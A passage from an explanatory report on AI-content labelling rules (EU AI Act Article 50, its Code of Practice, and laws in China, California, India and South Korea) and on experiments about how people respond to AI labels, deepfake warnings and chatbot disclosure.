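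The law exempts AI that only helps with standard editing or doesn't substantially change what the user put in. The guidelines' examples include correcting grammar, removing red-eye and colouring a black-and-white photograph. Summaries must be marked, and so must photographs if AI has changed their meaning by removing a person. Systems authorised by law to detect or investigate crime are also exempt.

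Translations are exempt too. Anthropic's watermark may appear in an essay that Claude has translated, but a university that finds it can't conclude from it that the law regards the essay as AI-generated. The exemption also covers assistive technology that only conveys a disabled person's own words. A man who has lost his speech can therefore use an AI version of his voice without marking it, although other realistic imitations of a particular person's voice must be marked.

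The guidelines leave out computer code, outputs of only a few words, and messages that only machines read. An AI agent's click on a website button doesn't count as content, but an email it writes to a person does.

Article 50(2) has applied to new systems since 2 August 2026. Faegre Drinker's *EU AI Act Commission Confirms Transparency Code of Practice as Adequate* (2026) explains that the AI Omnibus, a law amending the AI Act, gave systems already on the market until 2 December to comply. Providers don't have to mark older output, so even perfect compliance would leave years of unmarked AI pictures in circulation.

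### What deployers must label

Since 2 August, Article 50(4) has required deployers (the organisations and professionals that use AI systems) to label deepfakes, with no extra time for older systems. The Act defines a deepfake as AI-made or AI-altered images, audio or video that resemble existing people, objects, places or events and would falsely appear authentic.

The guidelines interpret "existing" broadly. A realistic picture of an invented person can be a deepfake because such a person could plausibly exist, but a picture of an elephant driving a car isn't one. A picture can be a deepfake even if the deployer doesn't intend to deceive anyone. A company that uses AI to make its product look better in an advertisement than in real life may have to label the picture.

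People must be able to notice the label without a tool, so an invisible watermark isn't enough. The European Commission's Code of Practice offers a free icon with the letters "AI", which deployers can combine with "generated" or "modified". A deepfake video should show the label at the beginning and again after interruptions such as advertising breaks. An audio deepfake should usually begin with a short spoken notice. For evidently artistic or satirical works, the label can appear somewhere less intrusive, such as the credits of a film.

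The labelling duty for text is much narrower. It covers only AI text that someone publishes to inform the public about matters of public interest, and it doesn't apply if a human has reviewed the text and a person or organisation takes editorial responsibility for it. A newspaper doesn't have to label an AI summary that its editors have checked, but a website that posts AI articles about EU policy without checking them must label them. The website can't avoid the duty by having another AI edit the articles and a person correct the grammar.

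This exemption is reasonable because readers can hold a publisher responsible for mistakes, whoever or whatever wrote the article. But even if every publisher obeyed the law, an unlabelled article could be entirely AI-written, so a missing label is almost useless for telling whether a human wrote the text.

### One fake photograph

Suppose an AI system produces a realistic picture of a collapsed bridge in a real town. Several people and companies might handle it:

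| Who | Duty under Article 50 |
|---|---|
| The provider of the image generator | Mark the picture and make a detector available |
| A charity that makes the picture for a fundraising advertisement | Label it visibly |
| A private person who makes the picture and posts it on social media | None |
| The platform that carries the post | None |

The private person doesn't have to add a label because the Act exempts people who use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes. The guidelines specifically include in this exemption deepfakes that individuals post on social media in a personal capacity. An influencer who regularly earns money from posting would have to add a label. Yet a private person's fake could easily reach more people than the charity's, and viewers can't tell which rule applied to its maker.

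The Commission encourages platforms to preserve marks and labels, but Article 50 doesn't require it, so a platform can discard provenance records when it compresses pictures without violating the article. Another EU law, the Digital Services Act, requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce risks such as disinformation, and labelling deepfakes is one of the measures they can choose.

Open-source AI systems have to comply with Article 50, but models and other components that aren't complete systems don't. A developer who publishes only a model's parameters therefore has no duty to make the model mark its output, but a company that builds those parameters into an image app and offers it in the EU has to make sure the app's images are marked. Someone who runs the model at home may get unmarked pictures even though no company has broken the rule.

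### Two marks for pictures, one for text

The Code of Practice, published in June 2026, turns the Act's general wording into specific measures. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the EU's member states, declared it adequate on 8 and 9 July, according to Reed Smith's *Transparency obligations for AI-generated content* (2026). Companies that sign the code can use it to show that they comply with the law.

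Signatories agree to mark images, audio, video and documents such as PDFs with both an invisible watermark and digitally signed metadata that records AI's involvement. Each mark makes up for a weakness of the other, since metadata is easier to strip and a watermark is easier to forge.

Text in a chat window or on a web page can't carry metadata, so the code accepts a watermark alone, and requires one only when the text is longer than 200 tokens, or about 150 words. Most social media posts are shorter than that. A bot network could therefore use a compliant AI system to write thousands of unmarked comments.

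Signatories also have to provide a free detector. If the detector is expensive to run, companies with fewer than a million monthly users may charge people who make very large numbers of requests, but never regulators, journalists, fact-checkers, researchers or civil society groups.

For text watermarks, the code lets companies restrict the detector to verified experts because the results may be misleading. Anthropic and OpenAI both do this. The code requires these restrictions to be temporary but sets no end date.

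Anyone who does have access can ask for a digitally signed copy of the result, with the time of the check and a hash of the content. If a university claimed that an essay contained a watermark, for example, the student could ask for the signed copy and use the hash to check that the university had tested the right file. The signed copy wouldn't show whether the result was a false positive.

The code also requires signatories to make their watermark detectors work together by 2 February 2027, because people now have to try several companies' detectors. Signatories can build a shared detector, adopt a common way for one checking tool to consult others, or add a public "signpost" to the content that shows which detector to use. If this works, a fact-checker could upload a suspicious picture once and learn whether it carries any signatory's mark. A company that shuts down its detector without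 replacing it must give it to the authorities so they can still check old files.

### "Reliable" and "robust" have no pass mark

The Act requires marking methods to be reliable and robust as far as technically feasible. The code explains these terms in Commitment 3.

A method is reliable if its detector can distinguish the company's unaltered AI output from other content. Companies have to measure the detector's errors on content of different lengths, sizes and subjects. The samples must include content from other sources, since a test on marked output alone could not measure false positives.

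A method is robust if detection still works after someone changes the content. Companies have to test ordinary changes, such as compression, cropping and paraphrasing. They also have to test deliberate attacks, which include copying a watermark onto other content as well as removing it.

The code asks for a "high level" of reliability, in line with the state of the art, but sets no minimum detection rate or maximum false positive rate. It lists replacing words as an ordinary change, yet OpenAI's text detector misses most watermarks once someone has changed a quarter of the words. A teacher wouldn't call that robust, but OpenAI could argue that doing much better isn't technically feasible.

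The companies test their own methods before releasing a system and regularly afterwards. They can use their own benchmarks until the Commission's AI Office endorses common ones. They may invite independent experts to take part but don't have to. Authorities can ask for a company's documentation and for access to its marking and detection tools.

A single target for all content would have been a mistake, because one that suits images would be impossible to meet for short texts. But if each company chooses its own test texts, nobody can compare the results, and regulators will struggle to show that a company has fallen short. A common set of test texts and edits, with separate targets for different lengths, would solve much of this problem. The code encourages companies to help develop such benchmarks.

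### Who has signed

By 18 November 2026, 266 organisations had signed at least one part of the code, according to the European Commission (2026). Of these, 103 had signed the part for providers and 219 had signed the part for deployers, so 56 had signed both. The providers include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, as well as Black Forest Labs, which makes image generators, and Synthesia, which makes AI video presenters.

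The list doesn't include xAI, Midjourney, DeepSeek or Alibaba. They still have to obey the Act if their systems fall within its scope. The European Commission's *Signing the Code of Practice on transparency of AI-generated content* (2026) says that refusing to sign isn't a violation, but companies that don't sign must show that their own methods are adequate. They may have to compare those methods with the code's and may get more requests for information.

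A company that hasn't signed may still mark its output. ElevenLabs isn't on the list either, but it has adopted Google's SynthID watermark. The number of signatories is also a poor guide to how much output is marked, because a recruitment company counts the same as Google.

### China, California, India and South Korea

Other governments have made different choices about who has to act:

| Place | Main rules in force since | Who must act | Content covered |
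|---|---|---|---|
| EU | 2 August 2026 | Providers and professional deployers | Text, images, audio and video |
| China | 1 September 2025 | AI services, platforms and people who post | Text, images, audio, video and virtual scenes |
| California | 2 August 2026 | Providers with more than a million monthly users, with platforms and camera makers to follow | Images, audio and video |
| India | 20 February 2026 | Online services that create or carry AI content | Realistic images, audio and video |
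| South Korea | 22 January 2026 | AI businesses | Generative AI output, with stricter rules for realistic fakes |

China's Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content require AI services to add a visible label when their output could confuse or mislead the public, and to put information about the provider in the file's metadata. People who post AI content must declare it, so a private person who posted the fake picture of the bridge would have to say that it was AI-generated.

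Chinese platforms must also check each file's metadata. If the metadata identifies the content as AI-made, the platform must tell viewers. If the metadata is missing but the user has declared that AI made the content, the platform must say that it may be AI-generated. If both are missing but the platform finds other traces of AI, it must label the content as suspected AI.

This closes two gaps in the EU's rules, but it also creates risks. A "suspected" label can rest on a style detector's uncertain result, so genuine footage of a protest or an accident may get one by mistake. A Chinese AI service can give users a copy without a visible label if they ask and accept responsibility for labelling it, but the service must then keep records of the request for at least six months. Those records could expose a user who wanted to stay anonymous.

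California regulates fewer companies. Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026) explains that large providers must put a hidden mark in images, video and audio, offer users the option of a visible one, and provide a free public detector. The law's definition of a provider includes companies whose systems generate text, but it doesn't require them to mark that text, according to TechInformed's *California AI Transparency Act becomes operative*. The law therefore doesn't help people in California check whether an email was written by AI.

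Its later stages go further than Article 50. From January 2027, large platforms will have to detect standard provenance data in the content they distribute. The California Legislature's *California AI Transparency Act* also places duties on makers of cameras and other recording devices from January 2028, starting with newly produced models, so California will require signals for real pictures as well as AI-made ones. These plans may change, because legislators were considering amendments in August 2026.

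India amended its rules for online services in February 2026. Services that let people create realistic synthetic images, audio or video must label them prominently and, where technically feasible, embed permanent metadata. Large social media companies must ask users whether their uploads are synthetic and use technical tools to check the answers. A company that ignores the rules can lose its legal protection from liability for what users post, which could cost it far more than a modest fine.

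South Korea's AI Basic Act requires AI businesses to indicate that generative AI produced their output, with a clearer notice for realistic fakes. It doesn't require ordinary users to label what they post. The maximum fine is 30 million won, or roughly $20,000, and the government has promised a grace period of at least a year before it imposes any fines.

### Is it illegal to strip a mark?

In the EU, Article 50 doesn't forbid ordinary people from removing a mark. The code tries to fill part of this gap by requiring signatories to ban intentionally removing or tampering with metadata marks in their terms of use. Someone who breaks that rule could lose their account but wouldn't face a fine under Article 50.

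The terms don't have to prohibit removing watermarks, but the code forbids signatories from offering or advertising tools whose purpose is to defeat either kind of mark. A company that sells watermark-removal software can choose not to sign.

For open-source releases, the code requires even less of developers, who only have to say in the documentation that users shouldn't remove the metadata marks. This is compatible with open-source licences, which let people alter the software, but the notice won't stop anyone who wants unmarked output.

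California is stricter with companies that license AI systems from others. Under the California Legislature's *California AI Transparency Act* (2024), a provider that learns a licensee has altered a system so that it can no longer add the required marks must revoke the licence within 96 hours. The licensee must then stop using the system. This could work well against a company that has signed a contract and can be located, but revoking a licence doesn't delete a copy that an anonymous user has already downloaded.

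From 2027, AB 853, the 2025 amendment to California's law, also forbids large platforms from knowingly stripping standard provenance data, as far as technically feasible. Sites that host AI systems for download may not knowingly offer systems that lack the required marks. India's rules likewise forbid services from letting users remove labels or metadata.

China has the broadest ban on tampering with labels. Nobody may maliciously delete, alter, forge or hide the required labels, or supply tools or services that help others do so. Limiting the ban to malicious acts spares people who remove metadata for good reasons, such as protecting a source. But it also requires the authorities to judge motives, which is what has made California's 2019 bot law so hard to enforce.

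A ban on forging AI marks would probably do more good than a ban on removing them. Motives would also be easier to judge, since there are few innocent reasons to put an AI mark on a genuine photograph of a crime. Article 50 does not prohibit such forgery.

### Who checks, and what they can do

National authorities enforce most of Article 50, while the AI Office supervises systems, such as ChatGPT, whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model. Large companies face the same maximum fine as for undisclosed chatbots, €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the maximum is the lower amount, so a firm with a turnover of €10 million could pay at most €300,000.

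Some Chinese reports put the maximum fine for unmarked content at 7% of turnover. 凤凰网科技's *欧盟AI内容强制“打标”今起生效，未标记最高罚全球营收3%* (2026) points out that they confused it with the penalty for a different offence. On 2 December the EU also banned AI systems that make realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, whether or not the images are marked. Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026) says violations of that ban can cost €35 million or 7% of turnover.

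Poland's AI enforcement office began work on 28 October 2026 and was the first such national body in the EU to be fully set up, 凤凰网科技 reports. It can inspect companies, order them to fix violations, suspend the use of a system and impose fines. Common technical standards for marking were still being prepared when the deadline for older systems passed on 2 December, so companies may dispute what the law requires in particular cases.

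California's attorney general and local government lawyers can seek $5,000 per violation. As Morgan Lewis notes, individuals can't sue.

Regulators will find it much easier to check providers than deployers. An inspector can generate 1,000 pictures with a provider's tool, compress and crop them, and count how many the provider's detector recognises. To act against a deployer for an unlabelled deepfake, the inspector first has to show that AI made or altered it. If someone has removed the mark, proving this may require the deployer's own files or a witness.

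## How do people react to labels and to missing labels?

Most people say they want AI labels, and a label makes them somewhat less likely to believe a fake picture. But labels also make people doubt true stories, and they do little to make a good argument less persuasive. In several experiments, people trusted unlabelled pictures slightly more once they had seen labels on others. Disclosure can also hurt those who are honest. In one experiment, chatbots that said they were AI at the start of a sales call made about 80% fewer sales than those that didn't.

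### Noticing and understanding a label

People often overlook labels. For *Labeling AI-generated media online*, Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025) put a small banner below each labelled picture. Some respondents said they had missed it at first, even though they were looking at a single post in a survey. People scrolling through a feed will probably miss more. For *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025) held focus groups with 18 people from the EU and the United States, and many hadn't noticed labels on platforms that already used them.

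A label's wording matters because "AI-generated" describes how someone made a picture, while "misleading" is a judgement about what the picture conveys. Höltervennhoff and colleagues cite research in which people correctly linked "AI generated" with AI content but took "deepfake" and "manipulated" to mean that someone wanted to deceive them. *Labeling Synthetic Content* (2025) compared ten label designs. All ten led people to think that AI had made or edited the content, but people trusted some designs more than others.

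People also misjudge how much the AI did. Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, showed ten headlines to about 3,000 people in the United States and Britain and explained the label to some of them. One group read that a journalist had written the article and AI had polished it, another that AI had written a first draft from the journalist's sources, and a third that AI had chosen the topic and written everything. The label lowered the headlines' ratings only in the third group and in a group given no explanation. People who see only "AI-generated" therefore seem to assume that AI did all the work. The option of adding "modified" to the EU's icon may help a little, but the word could mean anything from a small retouch to a new background.

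More detailed labels have had mixed results. *Examining the Impact of Label Detail and Content Stakes on User Perceptions* (2025) found that people considered more detailed labels on pictures clearer and more trustworthy, and engaged with the posts just as much. But *Unspectacular Feed* (LeeYouk, 2026) cites a study of news in which detailed disclosures led readers to check sources more often and trust the news less, though they said they preferred the detail.

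Provenance records are harder to understand than labels. *Examining the Impact of Provenance-Enabled Media on Trust and Accuracy Perceptions* (2023) showed people records in three states. "Normal" meant nothing was wrong with the record, "incomplete" meant someone had edited the file with software that didn't update the record, and "invalid" meant someone had tampered with it. Participants got no explanation beforehand, just as they wouldn't on a real website. According to Höltervennhoff and colleagues, participants confused the credibility of the record with the credibility of the picture. That could hurt an honest newspaper, because readers might distrust a true photograph whose record is incomplete only because an editor cropped it in an old program.

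### Belief in pictures and headlines

Wittenberg and colleagues ran two experiments in late 2023 with 7,579 Americans. Each person saw one social media post with a misleading AI picture, with or without a label, and later rated how far they believed its claim. The table shows how much the labels reduced belief, in standard deviations. The last column shows roughly where a label would place someone who would otherwise be at the 50th percentile of belief.

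| Label | Fall in belief | New position |
|---|---|---|
| "AI-Generated" | 0.14 | 44th percentile |
| "False" | 0.23 | 41st percentile |
| "Manipulated" | 0.27 | 39th percentile |
| AI-generated and misleading (second experiment) | 0.34 | 37th percentile |

The "AI-Generated" label had no clear effect on whether people said they would share, like or comment on the post. In the first experiment, labels such as "False" and "Manipulated" made people less willing to share it. A platform that knows a picture is deceptive should therefore label it as deceptive rather than rely on an AI label to stop it spreading.

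Every picture in those experiments was misleading, so any fall in belief was an improvement. In Altay and Gilardi's first experiment, however, nearly 2,000 Americans rated 16 headlines, half of them true. An AI label lowered the ratings by 2.66 percentage points, compared with 9.33 for a "False" label, so people didn't treat the two labels as equivalent. But the AI label lowered ratings of true headlines about as much as false ones, and it had a similar effect on human-written headlines that carried it by mistake. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) found a similar drop in a random sample of British adults, which suggests that the effect isn't limited to people who sign up for online surveys.

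Höltervennhoff and colleagues ran the most informative test with pictures. They showed 1,354 people in the EU and the United States 24 posts, each pairing a true or false claim with an AI or human-made picture. The table compares people who saw labels on AI pictures with people who saw no labels.

| | AI picture | Human-made picture |
|---|---|---|
| True claim | Believed it less | No clear change |
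| False claim | Believed it less | Believed it more |

Only one of these changes was intended, and it was small. People correctly rejected false claims with AI pictures 84.9% of the time when the picture had a label and 82.1% when it didn't. They seem to have read "AI-generated" as "false" and a missing label as "true". Overall, people who saw labels were slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones, though the difference was barely statistically significant.

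Participants also relied on labels they didn't trust. In a group where every label was correct, 67% thought some AI pictures had no label, and 49% thought some human-made pictures had one. Even so, about three-quarters of the people who saw labels in the study wanted them on real platforms.

The harm to true stories may be limited for now, because few news organisations illustrate their reports with realistic AI pictures. *It Works When It Works*, which tested political images, found no such harm. Its labels changed people's beliefs about who or what had made an image, but not about whether the image was true.

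### Persuasion

Labels have even less effect on how persuasive people find an argument. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) asked 1,601 Americans for their views on one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Everyone then read a message that GPT-4o had written in favour of the policy. Some people were told that an expert AI model had written it, others that a human policy expert had, and the rest were told nothing about the author.

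The messages raised support by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. Of those who saw the AI label, 94.6% believed it, but their support rose just as much as that of people who saw no label. Given the margin of error, the label could have reduced the effect by up to about 1.7 points, which would still leave most of it intact. The label also didn't significantly change how accurate people thought the message was or whether they would share it.

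This fits with the results for pictures if people care about origin mainly when it affects the evidence. A photograph of an explosion is evidence that it happened because a camera was there, which isn't true of an AI picture. Readers can weigh the reasons in an argument for paying athletes, whoever wrote it. Headlines are closer to photographs, because readers usually can't check them and have to trust the source. But none of these experiments tested this explanation directly.

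Gallegos and colleagues also made it easier for the AI to persuade people by calling it an "expert", which ordinary labels don't do, and by choosing topics on which few people have firm views. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the research, describes another experiment in which people rated arguments as significantly less persuasive when the label named an AI instead of a human. But those ratings don't show whether people resisted the arguments, whereas Gallegos and colleagues measured whether people changed their minds.

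Even a clear warning that a video is a deepfake doesn't fully remove its influence. *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (Clark and Lewandowsky, 2026) reports three experiments with 673 people in total. Participants watched a deepfake of someone confessing to a crime or a moral offence, and some first read a warning that it was a deepfake. The confession still influenced people who had read the warning, so a label only partly protects the person shown in a deepfake.

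### Does a missing label make content more believable?

When some items carry a warning, people may conclude that somebody has checked the others and found nothing wrong. Pennycook and colleagues showed this "implied truth effect" in 2020 with fact-checking labels. In their first experiment, warnings lowered belief in labelled false headlines by about 3.2 points out of 100 and raised belief in unlabelled ones by about 1.1. The effect disappeared when they also put "Verified" labels on some headlines, presumably because people could then tell that nobody had checked the unlabelled ones.

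Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan (2026), in *Implied Authenticity Effect*, found a similar effect for AI labels. In April 2025 they showed 877 German Instagram users 12 posts, six with real photographs and six with AI pictures. In the groups that saw labels, three of the six AI pictures were labelled. The "AI-generated" label reduced belief that the pictured event had happened by 0.27 standard deviations. Seeing labels on some pictures raised belief in the unlabelled ones by 0.057 standard deviations, about a fifth as much. A "Misleading" label worked no better than "AI-generated", but its small print also mentioned AI, so the study didn't cleanly compare the two claims.

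*The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online*, with 11,044 respondents, also found that partial labelling made unlabelled content seem more authentic. Altay and Gilardi found no such effect for headlines. In *It Works When It Works*, seeing labels made the unlabelled AI pictures that came later seem more human-made, but it also made people more suspicious in general, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. The implied truth effect probably exists for AI labels on pictures, but it is small and doesn't appear in every study.

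Some extra trust in unlabelled pictures is reasonable, because a missing label is weak evidence that a picture wasn't made by AI. In the German experiment, AI made half of all the pictures but only three of the nine unlabelled ones. Trust clearly rose for real photographs, while any rise for unlabelled AI pictures was too small to confirm. The study wasn't large enough to establish that the two effects differed.

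People make the mistake of treating a missing label as evidence that a claim is true. In the experiment by Höltervennhoff and colleagues, people became more likely to believe false captions under human-made pictures. Those pictures rightly had no AI label, so more complete labelling wouldn't have prevented the error. AI labels on other people's posts could therefore help someone who spreads an old photograph with a false caption.

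### The liar's dividend

Fakes can also help someone deny real evidence. A politician caught on a genuine recording can call it a deepfake, and the claim is plausible because people know that deepfakes exist. The benefit to the liar is called the liar's dividend.

In *The Liar's Dividend*, Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024) measured how much politicians benefit from dismissing real scandals as fake. They ran five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Participants learned about a politician's real scandal and then read an invented response from that politician. Some responses were meant to create uncertainty, for example by claiming that nobody can tell what is real any more. Others were meant to rally supporters by accusing the politician's opponents of a smear.

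Both kinds of false denial increased support for the politician, and they worked better than apologising or saying nothing. According to EGAP's *How politicians’ claims of “fake news” undermine political accountability*, they increased support even among voters from other parties. In another experiment, a fact-check eliminated the gain in support.

Schiff and colleagues reported in a 2023 version of the paper that the denials worked against written reports but largely failed against video. That result is less reassuring now, because people have less reason to trust video than they did then. If viewers come to doubt video as they doubt text, the same denials could start to work against it. The experiments also didn't include AI labels or detectors. A politician who could point to a detector's mistaken verdict, like the one on the real video of Netanyahu, would have a stronger denial than any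 that participants read.

General warnings about fakes may make such denials easier to believe. In an experiment described in *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings*, people watched five videos, one of them a deepfake, after being warned that at least one was fake. Only 21.6% identified the deepfake as the only fake, and nearly half said that more than one video was fake. Labeling a particular fake is safer than telling people to be suspicious of everything.

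### When a chatbot discloses itself

*Machines versus Humans* (Luo, Tong and colleagues, 2019) reports an experiment in which more than 6,200 customers were randomly assigned to receive a sales call from a chatbot or a human. Chatbots that didn't disclose that they were chatbots sold as much as proficient workers and four times as much as inexperienced ones. When chatbots said what they were before the conversation, purchases fell by more than 79.7%.

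Customers thought the disclosed chatbot knew less and had less empathy, although undisclosed chatbots had sold as well as skilled staff. The loss in sales was smaller when the chatbot disclosed itself later in the call or the customer had used AI before. EU law now rules out late disclosure. The loss may have shrunk since 2019, because far more people have now used AI. The calls were also highly structured and unsolicited, so the result may not apply to someone who opens a help-desk chat.

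Distrust of an AI adviser doesn't always change what people do. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* cites an experiment in which people rated an adviser as less competent after learning it was an AI, but remained just as willing to use its advice. In another experiment, people were more willing to act on a language model's advice than on a lawyer's when they didn't know the source.

The sales experiment is a poor guide to how users of companion chatbots react to labels. People who open a companion app have usually chosen an AI, so a notice repeats something they already know. They can also depend on a companion while knowing it is software, so a reminder every three hours may neither drive them away nor protect them.

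### Why honest people hide their use of AI

People also lose others' trust when they disclose that they used AI in their work. Schilke and Reimann (2025), in *The transparency dilemma*, found this in 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants. Trust fell even when the disclosure was reworded, and whether it was voluntary or mandatory. Schilke and Reimann attribute the loss to a feeling that using AI makes the work less legitimate.

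Their results also suggest that people lose even more trust if someone else exposes them, according to the University of Arizona, where both researchers work. Hiding AI use is therefore a gamble. If a freelance writer would lose 10 points of a client's trust by disclosing AI use and 25 by being exposed, staying silent loses less trust on average whenever the chance of exposure is below 40%. Few clients can run a text watermark detector, and light rewriting defeats some detectors, so many writers would estimate the chance at well below 40%.

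A creator whom LeeYouk interviewed made finance posts for Instagram and used AI to extend pictures to fit the page. The creator didn't disclose this, partly because the edit seemed minor. The creator also feared that viewers who saw an AI label would assume AI had made the whole post and scroll past. The experiments on headlines suggest that this fear about viewers' assumptions is realistic. *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026) cites studies in which labelled posts got less engagement and warns that this could discourage disclosure. Other experiments found no such drop, but a creator whose income depends on views may not want to risk one.

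If honest users disclose their use of AI and are penalized for it while others stay silent, labels will mostly appear on the work of people who had little to hide. Unlabelled work will then include both human work and the AI work of people willing to conceal it, and readers who trust unlabelled work more will reward the concealment.

More specific labels might reduce the penalty. Headlines lost no credibility when Altay and Gilardi explained that AI had only polished a journalist's text. But Schilke and Reimann, who studied trust in a person, found no wording that protected it. The penalty may also be larger when people compare AI work with human work. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) describes an experiment by Jakesch and colleagues with Airbnb profiles, all written by humans. Telling people that AI had written a profile lowered their trust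 in the host only if they thought they were seeing a mixture of AI and human profiles. A host who discloses AI use when others don't may therefore lose more trust than a host on a site where everyone does.
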